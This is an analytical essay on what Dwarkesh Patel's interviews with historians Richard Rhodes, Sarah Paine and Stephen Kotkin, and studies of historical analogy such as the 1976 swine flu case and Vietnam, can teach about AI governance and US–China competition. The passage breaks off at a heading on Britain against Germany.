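# Learning from history for AI geopolitics and governance: Dwarkesh Patel's interviews with Richard Rhodes, Sarah Paine and Stephen Kotkin

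## The interviews and the case for learning from history

Dwarkesh Patel is an American podcaster who records long conversations with AI researchers, technology executives and scholars. Between 2023 and 2025 his guests included three historians. Richard Rhodes won a Pulitzer Prize for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Sarah Paine teaches history and strategy at the US Naval War College. Stephen Kotkin, a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, has published two of three planned volumes on Joseph Stalin. Many people who work on AI or its governance treat these interviews as preparation for thinking about US–China competition and the control of a dangerous technology.

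Readers and listeners usually take away a historical analogy, an inference that because a present case resembles a past one in some respects, it will resemble it in others. Readers of Rhodes compare AI with nuclear weapons, and listeners to Paine and Kotkin compare today's China with imperial Japan or the Soviet Union. Officials have long reasoned this way about war and public health, and scholars have studied how well they did it.

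### The recordings

Patel came to the historians through his work on AI. His episode list for early 2025 includes interviews with Satya Nadella of Microsoft and two leaders of Google's Gemini models, released around the time of Paine's first lectures. In March 2025 he announced an oral history of AI, *The Scaling Era*. The historical series began with the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb* (2023), and most of the later episodes feature Paine.

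| Date | Historian | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Rhodes | The making of the atomic bomb |
| October 2023 | Paine | Second World War, Taiwan, Ukraine, maritime and continental powers |
| 16 January 2025 | Paine | The war for India |
| 23 January 2025 | Paine | Why Japan lost |
| 30 January 2025 | Paine | How Mao conquered China |
| 10 July 2025 | Kotkin | How Stalin became a dictator |
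| Later lectures, 2025 | Paine | Britain against Hitler; Russia and China |
| 19 December 2025 | Paine | Why Russia lost the Cold War |

Patel first raises AI fourteen minutes into *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, when he tells Rhodes that his book has become a cult classic among people working on AI, which Rhodes had not known. Much later, Rhodes returns to AI unprompted in an answer about Robert Oppenheimer and the physicist Niels Bohr, and Patel then spends about six minutes comparing AI with the bomb. Patel draws the detailed parallels, matching particular AI researchers and engineers with their counterparts on the bomb project. Rhodes makes only the broad judgement that AI will be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy".

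Kotkin brings up AI himself in his first answer in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Stephen Kotkin — How Stalin became the most powerful dictator in history* (2025), naming it beside tanks and aeroplanes as something a dictatorship wants to import without also importing freedom, property rights and the separation of powers. Patel then asks whether France would be in any danger if its AI fell behind Germany's. Near the end, Kotkin mentions AI once more, saying that a regime's repressive apparatus consists of people, not AI. His closing remarks on China's hopes for technology refer to computers, surveillance and "tech" in general, so applying them to today's AI models is an extrapolation. In his published reading notes, *On Kotkin's 2 volumes on Stalin*, Patel himself asks whether America will feel compelled to race China on AI, as tsarist Russia raced Germany on industry.

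Paine's recordings have the least to do with AI. In Patel's October 2023 interview, *Sarah C. M. Paine*, neither speaker mentions it in the opening chapters, which cover grand strategy and the Second World War. AI does not appear in the chapter titles of that interview or of the lectures on Britain and Hitler and on the Cold War. It does appear on the Dwarkesh Podcast page for the India lecture, in a sponsor's advertisement for a military language model.

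### Why study history at all

Researchers can't rerun a great-power crisis with one condition changed, so the past is their only source of cases for such rare and dangerous events. Even a single case can help designers see a question they would otherwise miss. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team behind the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, draws such a question from the case of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 Petrov's warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and he judged the alarm false because a real attack would have been far larger. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre asks what an AI system would have done in Petrov's place. Engineers can't estimate a failure rate from one incident, but they can learn from it to test whether a system would recognize that a reported attack makes no strategic sense.

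History also gives some insight into how rivals reason. By 1945 Japan's economy was about a tenth the size of America's, and Japan produced roughly a thirteenth as much coal or steel. An analyst with only those figures would have expected an early surrender. In the Patel interview, Paine attributes Japan's persistence to political and social pressures. Prime minister Tojo Hideki expected to lose office if he backed down on anything, and soldiers who came home defeated brought dishonour on their families and home districts.

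Studying history also gives people a wider range of outcomes to consider. In *Stephen Kotkin — How Stalin became the most powerful dictator in history*, Kotkin tells Patel that someone living before 1917 would have predicted socialism in Germany, which had the largest socialist party, and fascism in Russia, which had a mass antisemitic right, but the reverse happened. A book excerpt published by the history site Bunk recommends looking at the past as the people living through it did, "through a foggy windshield, not a rearview mirror". *The critical role of history in scenario thinking* (Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright, 2016) makes a similar case to planners, arguing that history helps them trace causes and question conventional assumptions, provided they do not rely on it so heavily that they overlook how the future may differ.

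Some institutions have acted on the argument. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May taught a course called Uses of History to future officials at Harvard. The scholars Graham Allison and Niall Ferguson want the US president to have a standing council of historians, as Zimmerman notes in *The Strategy Leader's Craft*. People in AI use history less formally. Colleagues recommend Rhodes's book, blogs such as Windows on Theory review it (*Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, 2023), and people who propose international bodies for AI borrow the designs of CERN, the European physics laboratory, or of the UN's climate panel.

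The Harvard course had a more defensive aim than most of this enthusiasm suggests. Alex Keyssar, who taught it with May, told the Harvard Kennedy School that it was about "how to avoid being led astray by a mistaken analogy". Patel is tempted by such analogies himself. He tells Rhodes that he tries not to draw too many connections, because whenever he reads history he thinks "this is exactly like so and so".

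### Testing an analogy: swine flu in 1976

Neustadt and May turned the course into a book, *Thinking in Time* (1986). In their main procedure, staff write down what they know about the present case, what is unclear and what they presume before anyone argues from the past. When somebody offers an analogy, staff list how it resembles the present case and how it differs. According to War on the Rocks, a defence publication, Neustadt and May hoped this would become standard staff practice and slow the rush to act. A reader's summary on the website Obsidian Rook gives some related steps: asking for the story as well as the problem, looking for other analogies, including concealed ones, and drawing up a timeline.

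The American swine flu programme of 1976 is a good worked example, because Neustadt had already studied it with the physician Harvey Fineberg. In January of that year, recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four cases, including the fatal one. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) and their chapter *Reflections* contain enough detail to reconstruct what the lists might have looked like when the government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March.

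| Heading | Position in March 1976 |
|---|---|
| Known | Thirteen recruits had fallen ill with the virus, and one of them had died. Blood tests suggested up to 500 infections, so the virus was passing between people. Searches elsewhere in New Jersey, at other camps and abroad found no similar spread. People under 50 had no specific antibodies. |
| Unclear | Whether the virus would spread beyond the camp. How deadly it was, since no laboratory test could measure virulence. Whether earlier human cases had gone unreported. |
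| Presumed | A pandemic follows whenever the virus's surface proteins change sharply. Pandemics arrive about once a decade. One dose per person would do. There would be no need for legislation on liability. Stockpiling the vaccine would be no use. |

Writing the presumptions down exposes a weakness in the talk of cycles. The influenza specialist Edwin Kilbourne pointed to pandemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968, eleven years apart, but that pattern rests on three events and predicts the next pandemic in 1979. Another theory held that old strains return once enough people without immunity have accumulated, but the two doctors who proposed it expected a swine-type virus between about 1985 and 1991. Neither idea predicted 1976, yet both made the Fort Dix finding seem unsurprising.

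Many people compared the outbreak to the pandemic of 1918, which was associated with some 20 million deaths worldwide and 500,000 in the United States. The Fort Dix virus was of a similar type, it had infected fit young men in uniform, and hardly anyone under 50 had protection. But many victims in 1918 had died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors could treat with antibiotics by 1976. A virus of the same sort had also circulated through the 1920s without killing on a comparable scale. The one man who died at Fort Dix had gone on a night march while ill, and the ordinary flu strain of that winter was already outcompeting the new virus inside the camp.

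CDC's director, David Sencer, recommended vaccinating the whole population, and President Gerald Ford agreed. Part of the hurry was justified, because makers grow flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and the poultry industry was about to slaughter the roosters needed to fertilise them. But that deadline applied only to manufacture. Sencer's memorandum combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inoculate everybody, which could have waited.

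Several assumptions then proved wrong. Children did not respond to a single dose. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them against legal claims. The programme had a budget of $137 million and immunised 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Officials halted the programme on 16 December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disease, among the vaccinated. According to History News Network, there were reports of 500 cases and more than 30 deaths.

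Neustadt and Fineberg think officials could have done better in March by making the vaccine but starting injections only on a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They draw the idea from Dr Alexander, an adviser who had asked Sencer, in substance, what evidence, about which things and by when, would make officials change course, and to what. They also wanted experts to put numbers on their beliefs, since two people who give different probabilities have to explain why. Sencer declined to do so and was proud of it.

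Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar (2006) answered the critics in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. They argue that once the virus had spread to other groups, it would have spread faster than any campaign could vaccinate, and that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact. Their argument is strong. Leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a second outbreak, but the actual campaign reached fewer than a quarter of Americans in ten weeks. The sceptics' estimate rested on another presumption, that visible danger would speed everything up. But Sencer and Millar's objection is to waiting, and it does not weaken the advice to write down in advance what would stop the programme.

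The two accounts also differ over who brought up 1918. Sencer and Millar recall that CDC deliberately played it down, comparing the threat with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and that a health department official raised it in a memo to the White House. Neustadt and Fineberg found it in CDC's own press briefing of 19 February. They doubt that lists would have stopped the programme. Officials with 1918 in mind would presumably still have gone ahead with some positive response, but more careful thought would have changed its emphasis and scope. This modest claim rests on a case picked and analysed after the outcome was known.

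### What officials do with analogies

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied decisions that did far more harm in *Analogies at War* (1992). Khong used government documents and interviews with former officials to reconstruct how Lyndon Johnson's administration decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and then send large ground forces to the South. Three comparisons mattered most: the Korean War; the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia; and Dien Bien Phu, the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954.

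Khong argues that decision-makers use analogies to define a situation, judge the stakes and find a possible response. They then use them to assess whether each option will succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries. On Vietnam, decision-makers used Korea for all six purposes. The comparison made Vietnam look like outside aggression against a southern state, with high stakes, and suggested that American troops could succeed. It also suggested that China might intervene, as it had when American forces advanced north in Korea. Khong uses this to explain both why Johnson intervened and why he chose gradual bombing and a ground war in the South over harsher options that might have brought China in.

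Khong found that officials chose their analogies badly, picking them for surface resemblance and keeping them even when colleagues pointed out the flaws. In 1965 George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote what amounted to a list of differences between Korea and Vietnam. South Korea had had a stable government, the United States had fought there under a United Nations mandate, and the war had begun with an open invasion. South Vietnam faced an insurgency under a succession of weak governments. Ball preferred the French precedent, but the decision-makers had his list and it did not change their decision.

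May had reached a similar view of policymakers in general. According to Farnam Street's summary, he thought they seize on the first analogy that comes to mind without asking how it might mislead them. The decision to fight in Korea was itself made this way. Neustadt and May, in a passage quoted in Obsidian Rook's *ALLURING_ANALOGS* (2015), call the comparison with the 1930s "irresistible" to the Americans who made it. Fifteen years later, their successors used Korea as the model for Vietnam.

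The analogies may not have caused any of this. Officials may decide first and look for a precedent afterwards, and Mumford (2015) argues that in the decade of the Iraq and Afghanistan wars analogies increasingly served to justify policy rather than inform it. Khong replies that in 1965 officials used the same comparisons in private as in public, and that the Korea analogy fits the particular option they chose. This is good evidence for one administration, but it does not show how often people who compare AI with the Manhattan Project are reasoning from the comparison and how often they are only using it to win support.

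### How well experts forecast

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, presents the best-known evidence on whether knowing more history makes someone a better judge of what comes next. Over nearly two decades, Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. They assigned probabilities to possible outcomes, typically three, such as no change, more of something or less of it. On average the experts did about as well as someone who gave each outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that projected past trends forward. Specialists were hardly better inside their own field than outside it.

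Style of thought made more difference. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions did better than those who fitted events to one big theory. This is evidence against taking a single template for AI from Rhodes, and gives some support to collecting rival precedents. The success of the trend rules is a separate reason for caution about historical stories, because those rules use the past only as a series of numbers.

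Later work tested training directly, in a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies funded from 2011. Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to a course of an hour or less, or to no course. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, 2016) reports that the trained groups were roughly 6 to 11 per cent more accurate over four years. Among other things, the course taught people to start from how often an event had occurred in comparable past cases. This is close to Neustadt and May's advice to look for more than one analogy, but people can learn to use base rates without studying history. Apparently nobody has run a trial of historical training itself, which would assign some people to spend months studying Rhodes, Paine and Kotkin and others to do something else, then score the judgements of both groups.

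## Richard Rhodes on the atomic bomb as a precedent for AI

Patel told Rhodes that *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* had found unexpected readers among people building AI. The book starts with scattered scientific hints and ends with a working weapon, and Patel said these readers think they are partway through a similar story. He guessed that they must be "at page 400 in their minds". Rhodes replied that he and Patel should talk later about unintended consequences. Enthusiasm for the book has lasted. In *Visiting Anthropic’s Favorite Atomic Author*, the journalist Cory Weinberg reported that the employee book club at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ordered 100 copies and had Rhodes in to speak in late 2025.

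Patel's main parallel is between the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard conceived in 1933, and the scaling laws of AI. In both cases a few people extrapolated from small results to an enormous one. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons that split other nuclei. If every split causes two more, eighty rounds produce about 10²⁴ splits, roughly enough to split every atom in half a kilogram of uranium-235 and release as much energy as nine thousand tons of TNT. Scaling laws describe how a language model's predictions improve as developers make it larger and train it on more data.

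But the physicists had a theory to calculate from. As Windows on Theory points out, they estimated a bomb's size with pen and paper, and predicted roughly how plutonium would behave before anyone had made any. Scaling laws, by contrast, are curves fitted to the performance of earlier models. They forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but nobody can use them to calculate how large a model must be to do a particular job.

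Patel also compares Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, to Szilard, because Sutskever saw early that larger networks might reach human-level intelligence. (Patel says that Sutskever trained a network called ImageNet. The network was AlexNet, which Sutskever and two colleagues trained in 2012 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures.) Weinberg says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, identifies with Szilard. The comparison suits both men because Szilard foresaw the chain reaction and then campaigned to keep it under human control.

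Finally, Patel compares a friend who gets AI chips to run efficiently to the chemists and metallurgists whom the bomb project needed to separate isotopes. The comparison is accurate but has little predictive value, because most new industries run short of specialists. Someone who works on AI governance makes the related point in *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly* that developers naturally enjoy the science and engineering, but the final chapters, where scientists and officials face the political consequences, are more useful for policy.

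### Why the bomb came when it did

Patel asked whether anyone would have built the bomb without the Second World War. Rhodes thinks someone would have, though more slowly. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in 1938, and journals and newspapers spread the news worldwide. Within a week of the news reaching Berkeley, Oppenheimer had a rough drawing of a bomb on his blackboard. Physicists in France, Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and Japan all began thinking about weapons. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, the Polish physicist says he had the idea by February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind. The war made the work urgent because the Allies knew that fission was a German discovery and had no spy who could tell them what Germany had done with it.

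This is good evidence that the idea was inevitable, but weaker evidence that the weapon was. Germany had a head start but never built a bomb. Rhodes says its scientists did not work out how much material they needed and kept thinking in terms of a reactor. Sweden had the knowledge but gave up because its scientists realized that two Soviet hydrogen bombs could destroy the country. Rhodes says President Kennedy feared there would be thirty nuclear powers by 1980, but there are still only nine. Rhodes's history therefore does not show that AI companies cannot stop, because a government or company still has to choose and pay for a project even when many people will make the discovery behind it.

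One of the most important documents in the story dates from 1940. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists who had fled the Nazis, were living in Britain as enemy aliens, which barred them from secret war work. They calculated how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need and arrived at about a pound. Rhodes puts the true figure at about 125 pounds, but an aeroplane can carry either. They also estimated that a plant to separate the uranium would cost no more than a battleship. Since no shelter would withstand such a bomb, they argued, the only protection was to threaten a reply in kind. (Rhodes places the two men at Manchester, but they worked in Birmingham.)

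This was a theory of deterrence, five years before anybody had a bomb. Rotblat had similarly reasoned in 1939 that Britain needed the weapon to deter Hitler from using one. The argument gave the people who most feared the bomb a reason to start building it.

### Secrecy and the open world

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know only enough for his or her own job. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the women who ran the uranium separation machines kept a needle within a marked range without knowing what they were making. Oppenheimer objected that research could not work like this, because a discovery in one laboratory would never reach the person who needed it in another. Groves reluctantly allowed open discussion at Los Alamos, but put the laboratory behind barbed wire in a remote part of New Mexico.

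Groves hid the project from the American public, and largely from Harry Truman until he became president. Soviet scientists, however, noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing, and Soviet spies then supplied details. Rhodes told Patel that the Soviet bomb would probably have taken no longer without the spying, but Windows on Theory cites an estimate from his book that it saved about two years.

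Ord (2022) argues from the Manhattan Project's leaks that developers should not put off safety research until just before they build very powerful AI. As Hatz (2025) explains in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Ord expects ideas to leak even from a laboratory as closely guarded as Los Alamos, so the leading developer would have close rivals and little time for safety work. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. AI companies' leads are much shorter than that, so if anything Ord's worry is more serious for AI than the bomb's history suggests.

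The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to extend the openness of science to relations between states. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), which the US National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints in part as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls that Bohr used to come to his room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he expected between East and West. Bohr believed the bomb could also make large wars impossible, provided governments gave up secrecy and created what he called an open world.

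Rhodes thinks the only sensible plan anyone has produced for international control is the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946, which Oppenheimer helped a State Department committee write. As he describes it, inspectors could visit any country whenever they chose. If they found a secret bomb programme, other governments would have six months or a year to try diplomacy, then wage conventional war, and finally build their own bombs. Countries would be deterred by each other's knowledge of how to make the weapon.

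The plan Hatz describes would have required much more of governments than the podcast suggests. Under it, states would have handed the technology to an international body, which would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work.

Patel objected that a country caught cheating might finish its bomb while the others were still negotiating or fighting. Rhodes replied that governments could lengthen the warning time in stages, first by storing warheads ten miles from their missiles and then farther away, with each side watching the other. He conceded that the surveillance of 1946 could not have supported the scheme. Bernard Baruch, the financier who took the American proposal to the United Nations, added an enforcement army and a provision letting the United States keep its bombs until every other country had signed. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and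 Rhodes doubts that it would have accepted even the original version, since no major power will let another keep a monopoly.

The scheme gains time because enriching uranium is slow and needs a large plant. A trained AI model is a set of files that anyone who has them can copy quickly, so inspectors would need to start watching before training finished. Existing nuclear inspection is also a weaker precedent than Rhodes suggests. He told Patel that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can account for all the world's warheads and may inspect anywhere without permission, except in North Korea. But its inspectors do not count the warheads of the nuclear-armed states. Their main job is to check that countries without the bomb are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons.

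### Why almost nobody left

By 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany was not close to a bomb. Patel asked why so few of the scientists who had joined out of fear of Hitler stopped work. Rhodes said that only Rotblat did, and that he left in May 1945 when he heard of Germany's defeat.

Rotblat himself gives a different date. He asked to leave towards the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He says the same in the National Security Archive interview. According to a 2005 note in The New York Review of Books, he decided to leave because of evidence that an American intelligence team had found in Strasbourg. *Joseph Rotblat dies* (2005), the obituary in Physics World, makes the same mistake as Rhodes and says that Rotblat resigned after the German surrender.

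Rotblat left five months before Germany surrendered, not after the surrender as in Rhodes's version. Germany was still fighting, but new intelligence had removed his particular reason for building the bomb. Leaving then was much harder than leaving after a surrender, and it is a closer parallel for someone who joined an AI company to keep a less careful rival from building advanced AI first.

Rotblat also gives a better answer to Patel's question than Rhodes does. The reason he heard most often was that colleagues were curious whether their calculations were right, and they meant to join the argument about using the bomb only after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

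Secrecy probably helped keep the other scientists at Los Alamos. When James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told the intelligence chief there that Rotblat wanted to leave, the chief showed him a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. The chief later conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore never heard the one argument that might have made them reconsider. A company that wants its staff to keep questioning their reasons for building AI would need to let those who leave speak freely.

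### What Rhodes thinks about AI

Rhodes told Patel that AI frightens many people and that others are ignoring it. He said governments should certainly try to contain it with laws, as they have done with some success for nuclear weapons. When Patel asked why some physicists had forecast the bomb accurately and others had not, Rhodes offered no pattern. He said that in his experience physicists care little about the past or the future because they focus on their current work, and he suggested that scientists may not be the best forecasters.

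His own stories suggest a more specific answer. Many able people missed fission because they had the wrong model of the nucleus, even though they already had the equipment to produce it. Before 1938 most physicists pictured the nucleus as a small, hard rock from which they could only chip pieces. Ernest Rutherford, the leading British nuclear scientist, dismissed useful nuclear energy as "moonshine". Bohr pictured the nucleus as a wobbling drop of liquid, and Frisch and his aunt Lise Meitner used that picture to understand how a slow neutron could split it.

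Rhodes hardly mentioned the bomb when the podcaster Joseph Walker asked him in 2023 where the analogy between AI and the bomb holds. He said the obvious parallel was with the moral panics over novels, films, comic books, television and video games. But he expected serious trouble once people could no longer tell artificial material from real. He also mocked AI leaders for asking senators to regulate them while hoping not to be shut down.

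Rhodes had not changed his mind by the summer of 2026, when he was 89. He told Weinberg that people always expect a new technology to destroy the world, and that preachers once called coal the "devil's excrement". He thinks society slowly builds legal, moral and cultural controls around each technology. Amodei, by contrast, puts the chance of AI going very badly for civilization at 25 per cent.

Rhodes's general rule fits coal and cars better than nuclear weapons, which have not settled down in this way. He told Walker that luck and the courage of individual officers averted a nuclear exchange about thirteen times during the Cold War. People at AI companies can therefore draw on his history while disagreeing with him about AI, but they cannot cite him as an authority for comparing AI to the atomic bomb.

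### Where the likeness breaks down

| | Atomic bomb | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds and pays | The US government, in secret, for $2 billion and with more than 100,000 workers | Competing companies, with money from investors and customers |
| Physical inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium, scarce and slow to produce | Advanced chips from a few suppliers, plus data and methods that people can copy |
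| Visible test | An explosion that instruments can detect from abroad | Test scores and product releases, with no single decisive event |
| Civilian uses | Mainly electricity and medicine | Most industries |
| Making a second one | Needs more uranium or plutonium | Needs a copy of the files and chips to run it |

The Manhattan Project's cost is no longer exceptional. It cost roughly $35 billion at today's prices over about three years, a total of almost 1 per cent of one year's US GDP. In October 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for this year alone, more than 2 per cent of US GDP, though not all of it is for AI.

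Who controls the money matters more than the amount. Roosevelt could start the Manhattan Project by order, and his successor could have stopped it, whereas companies answer to shareholders and want as many customers as possible. Rhodes thinks the phrase "Manhattan Project" rarely fits, although some American politicians have called for a government-led one for AI. By 1942 the bomb's basic science was known, leaving a vast engineering job with one product and one customer.

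Controlling the inputs is the most disputed point. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others can't get without them. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. But smugglers have moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

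Supporters of chip controls accept some of this. Sastry and colleagues, cited by Hatz, concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing a trained model could undermine any control on hardware, but they still think hardware offers more leverage than data or algorithms. Baker, whom Hatz also reviews, argues that governments could reduce the difficulty of verifying an AI treaty to a level they have managed with nuclear arms if they focus on chips and develop verification methods early. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. AI Frontiers grants that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, which is all that Rhodes claimed the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would do.

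AI Frontiers also argues that even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's standing, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves. It allows one exception, a superintelligence that gave its maker a lasting lead. The people who rely most on the nuclear analogy are usually worried about that case, so the argument is most persuasive against applying the analogy to ordinary commercial AI.

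In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay for a research institute in Aachen, the Vienna historian Elisabeth Röhrlich considers it too simple to say, as people often do, that Hiroshima frightened governments into stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and that AI has had no such shock. Several founders of the nuclear order thought that they could not prevent the weapons from spreading, and governments did not create the IAEA until 1957 or agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968. The immediate effect of Hiroshima was in some ways the opposite, since it led Stalin to pour resources into his own bomb. An AI disaster might likewise speed up the race instead of producing the agreement that some advocates of regulation expect.

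Röhrlich also questions critics' assumption that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She writes that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes about where that line lay. Governments negotiated where to draw it and adopted the safeguards they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

### What scholars use the analogy for

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and sorted them into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic safety regulation draw least on the bomb. They cover reactor regulators, accident reporting and liability law, and some propose that AI developers prove in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, as nuclear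 operators do.

Most of the works acknowledge large differences between the technologies. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful in three ways that do not require a close resemblance. It supplies concepts for analysing strategy. It can help people avoid approaches that failed, as the Baruch Plan did when it seemed to lock in one country's lead. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving up control of the most powerful weapon in the world.

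The defence is reasonable, but if a policy offers a lesson whether or not it would transfer, no outcome could count against the analogy. Hatz also left out works that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case in enough depth. Her sample therefore consists of people who found the history worth using, and it cannot show how often the history has misled anyone.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power refrains from a bid for superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. Rhodes credits nuclear deterrence with the fall in war deaths, from about 15 million in 1943 to one or two million a year since 1945. But Doyle (2015), who worked at Los Alamos for nearly 17 years, rejects as biased and unsupported Rhodes's claim that the bomb changed the world for the better. The near misses Rhodes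 himself lists are another reason for doubt. Nobody knows how much of the peace was due to deterrence and how much to luck, and an AI strategy that copies deterrence would depend on the answer.

Considering a wider set of precedents helps guard against some of this. Michael Vermeer's 2024 study for RAND, an American research organization, compared nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Hatz cites it on the dominant role of private companies in AI and for its warning against overstating what such comparisons can show. The study predates much of the current debate about superintelligence, but its choice of cases is still useful because the internet and encryption, unlike uranium, spread as information.

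### International control in 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

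In substance, this plan draws more on reactor safety and aviation than on the control of the bomb. Nothing under those four headings would require a state to give up its technology or an international body to own the chips. But the promise of beneficial use recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal, which led to the IAEA. Röhrlich points out that Eisenhower was also trying to make nuclear technology respectable and to shape the new world order, and other governments may look for similar motives in a British plan.

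The Compact avoids Baruch's mistake of asking everyone else to give something up first. Disclosure and independent checks would most burden the countries with the leading AI companies, above all the United States and China, which also have the most to hide from each other. Another proposal published by AI Frontiers goes further and would have both governments give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies, without waiting for new verification technology. This is close to Bohr's open world, and it faces the obstacle that defeated his idea in the 1940s, because each government would have to let its main rival see how far ahead or behind it was.

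## Sarah Paine on maritime and continental powers and on understanding rivals

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would depend on each government's beliefs about what keeps it safe. Sarah Paine traces these beliefs largely to geography. She trained as a historian of Russia and China and learned about sea power only after joining the Naval War College. In Patel's October 2023 interview, *Why dictators keep making the same fatal mistake*, she calls the contrast between maritime and continental powers the biggest lesson of her career.

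### Two routes to security

Paine calls a country a maritime power if it can defend itself mainly at sea, as Britain and the United States can. Invaders have to cross water, so the country can rely on a navy and a small army and put the rest of its effort into trade. The profits pay for the navy and for allies who have armies. A maritime power can also usually choose whether and when to join a war. A continental power has neighbours who can invade by land whenever they choose, as Russia did in Ukraine.

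Paine sets out the traditional rules for a continental empire in Patel's *How Russia sabotaged China's rise*, an October 2025 lecture. Its ruler should never fight on two fronts and never tolerate a great power next door. He therefore weakens rising neighbours, absorbs failing ones and keeps buffer states in between. In August 1945 Soviet troops seized Manchuria from Japan and carried off, by her figures, 83 per cent of its electrical power equipment and 86 per cent of its mining equipment. Stalin later advised Mao to halt at the Yangtze, which would have left China divided. But Paine says Soviet arms and training were essential to Mao's victory, which gave Russia the strong neighbour that the rules forbid.

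The rules for continental powers set no limit on expansion, and neighbours who have seen how a ruler treats others do not become lasting allies. Paine thinks this is why continental empires so often overextend themselves. She calls conquest negative-sum because the conqueror destroys much of what he takes. Russia's seizure of Crimea and part of the Donbas in 2014 wrecked most of Crimea's tourist trade and businesses in the Donbas. Trade under agreed rules is positive-sum because both sides gain, and those gains have compounded since the Industrial Revolution. Paine (2025) estimates in her Foreign Affairs essay *By Land or by Sea* that coastal areas now create about two-thirds of the world's wealth.

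Paine recommends containing continental powers. She thinks maritime countries and their partners should shut aggressors out of trade, help the countries under attack, keep one another prosperous and wait. They should readmit any state that stops coveting its neighbours' land. In her view, sanctions are useful even if they don't change a ruler's mind, because even leaky ones slow his country's growth. She told Patel, in *How Hitler almost starved Britain*, that losing two percentage points of growth a year might lengthen the time an economy takes to double from 25 years to 75. That is about right for an economy growing at a little under 3 per cent. With the same loss, an economy growing at 5 per cent would take 23 years to double instead of 14, and after thirty years it would be 44 per cent smaller than it would have been without the loss.

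Paine's evidence is the gap between North and South Korea. But the two countries also have opposite economic systems, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap sanctions caused. Paine herself blames the Soviet Union's decline mainly on its own economic model. North Korea also shows that containment can leave a country poor for generations without removing the regime, and Paine warns against expecting a quick end.

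### Britain against Germany

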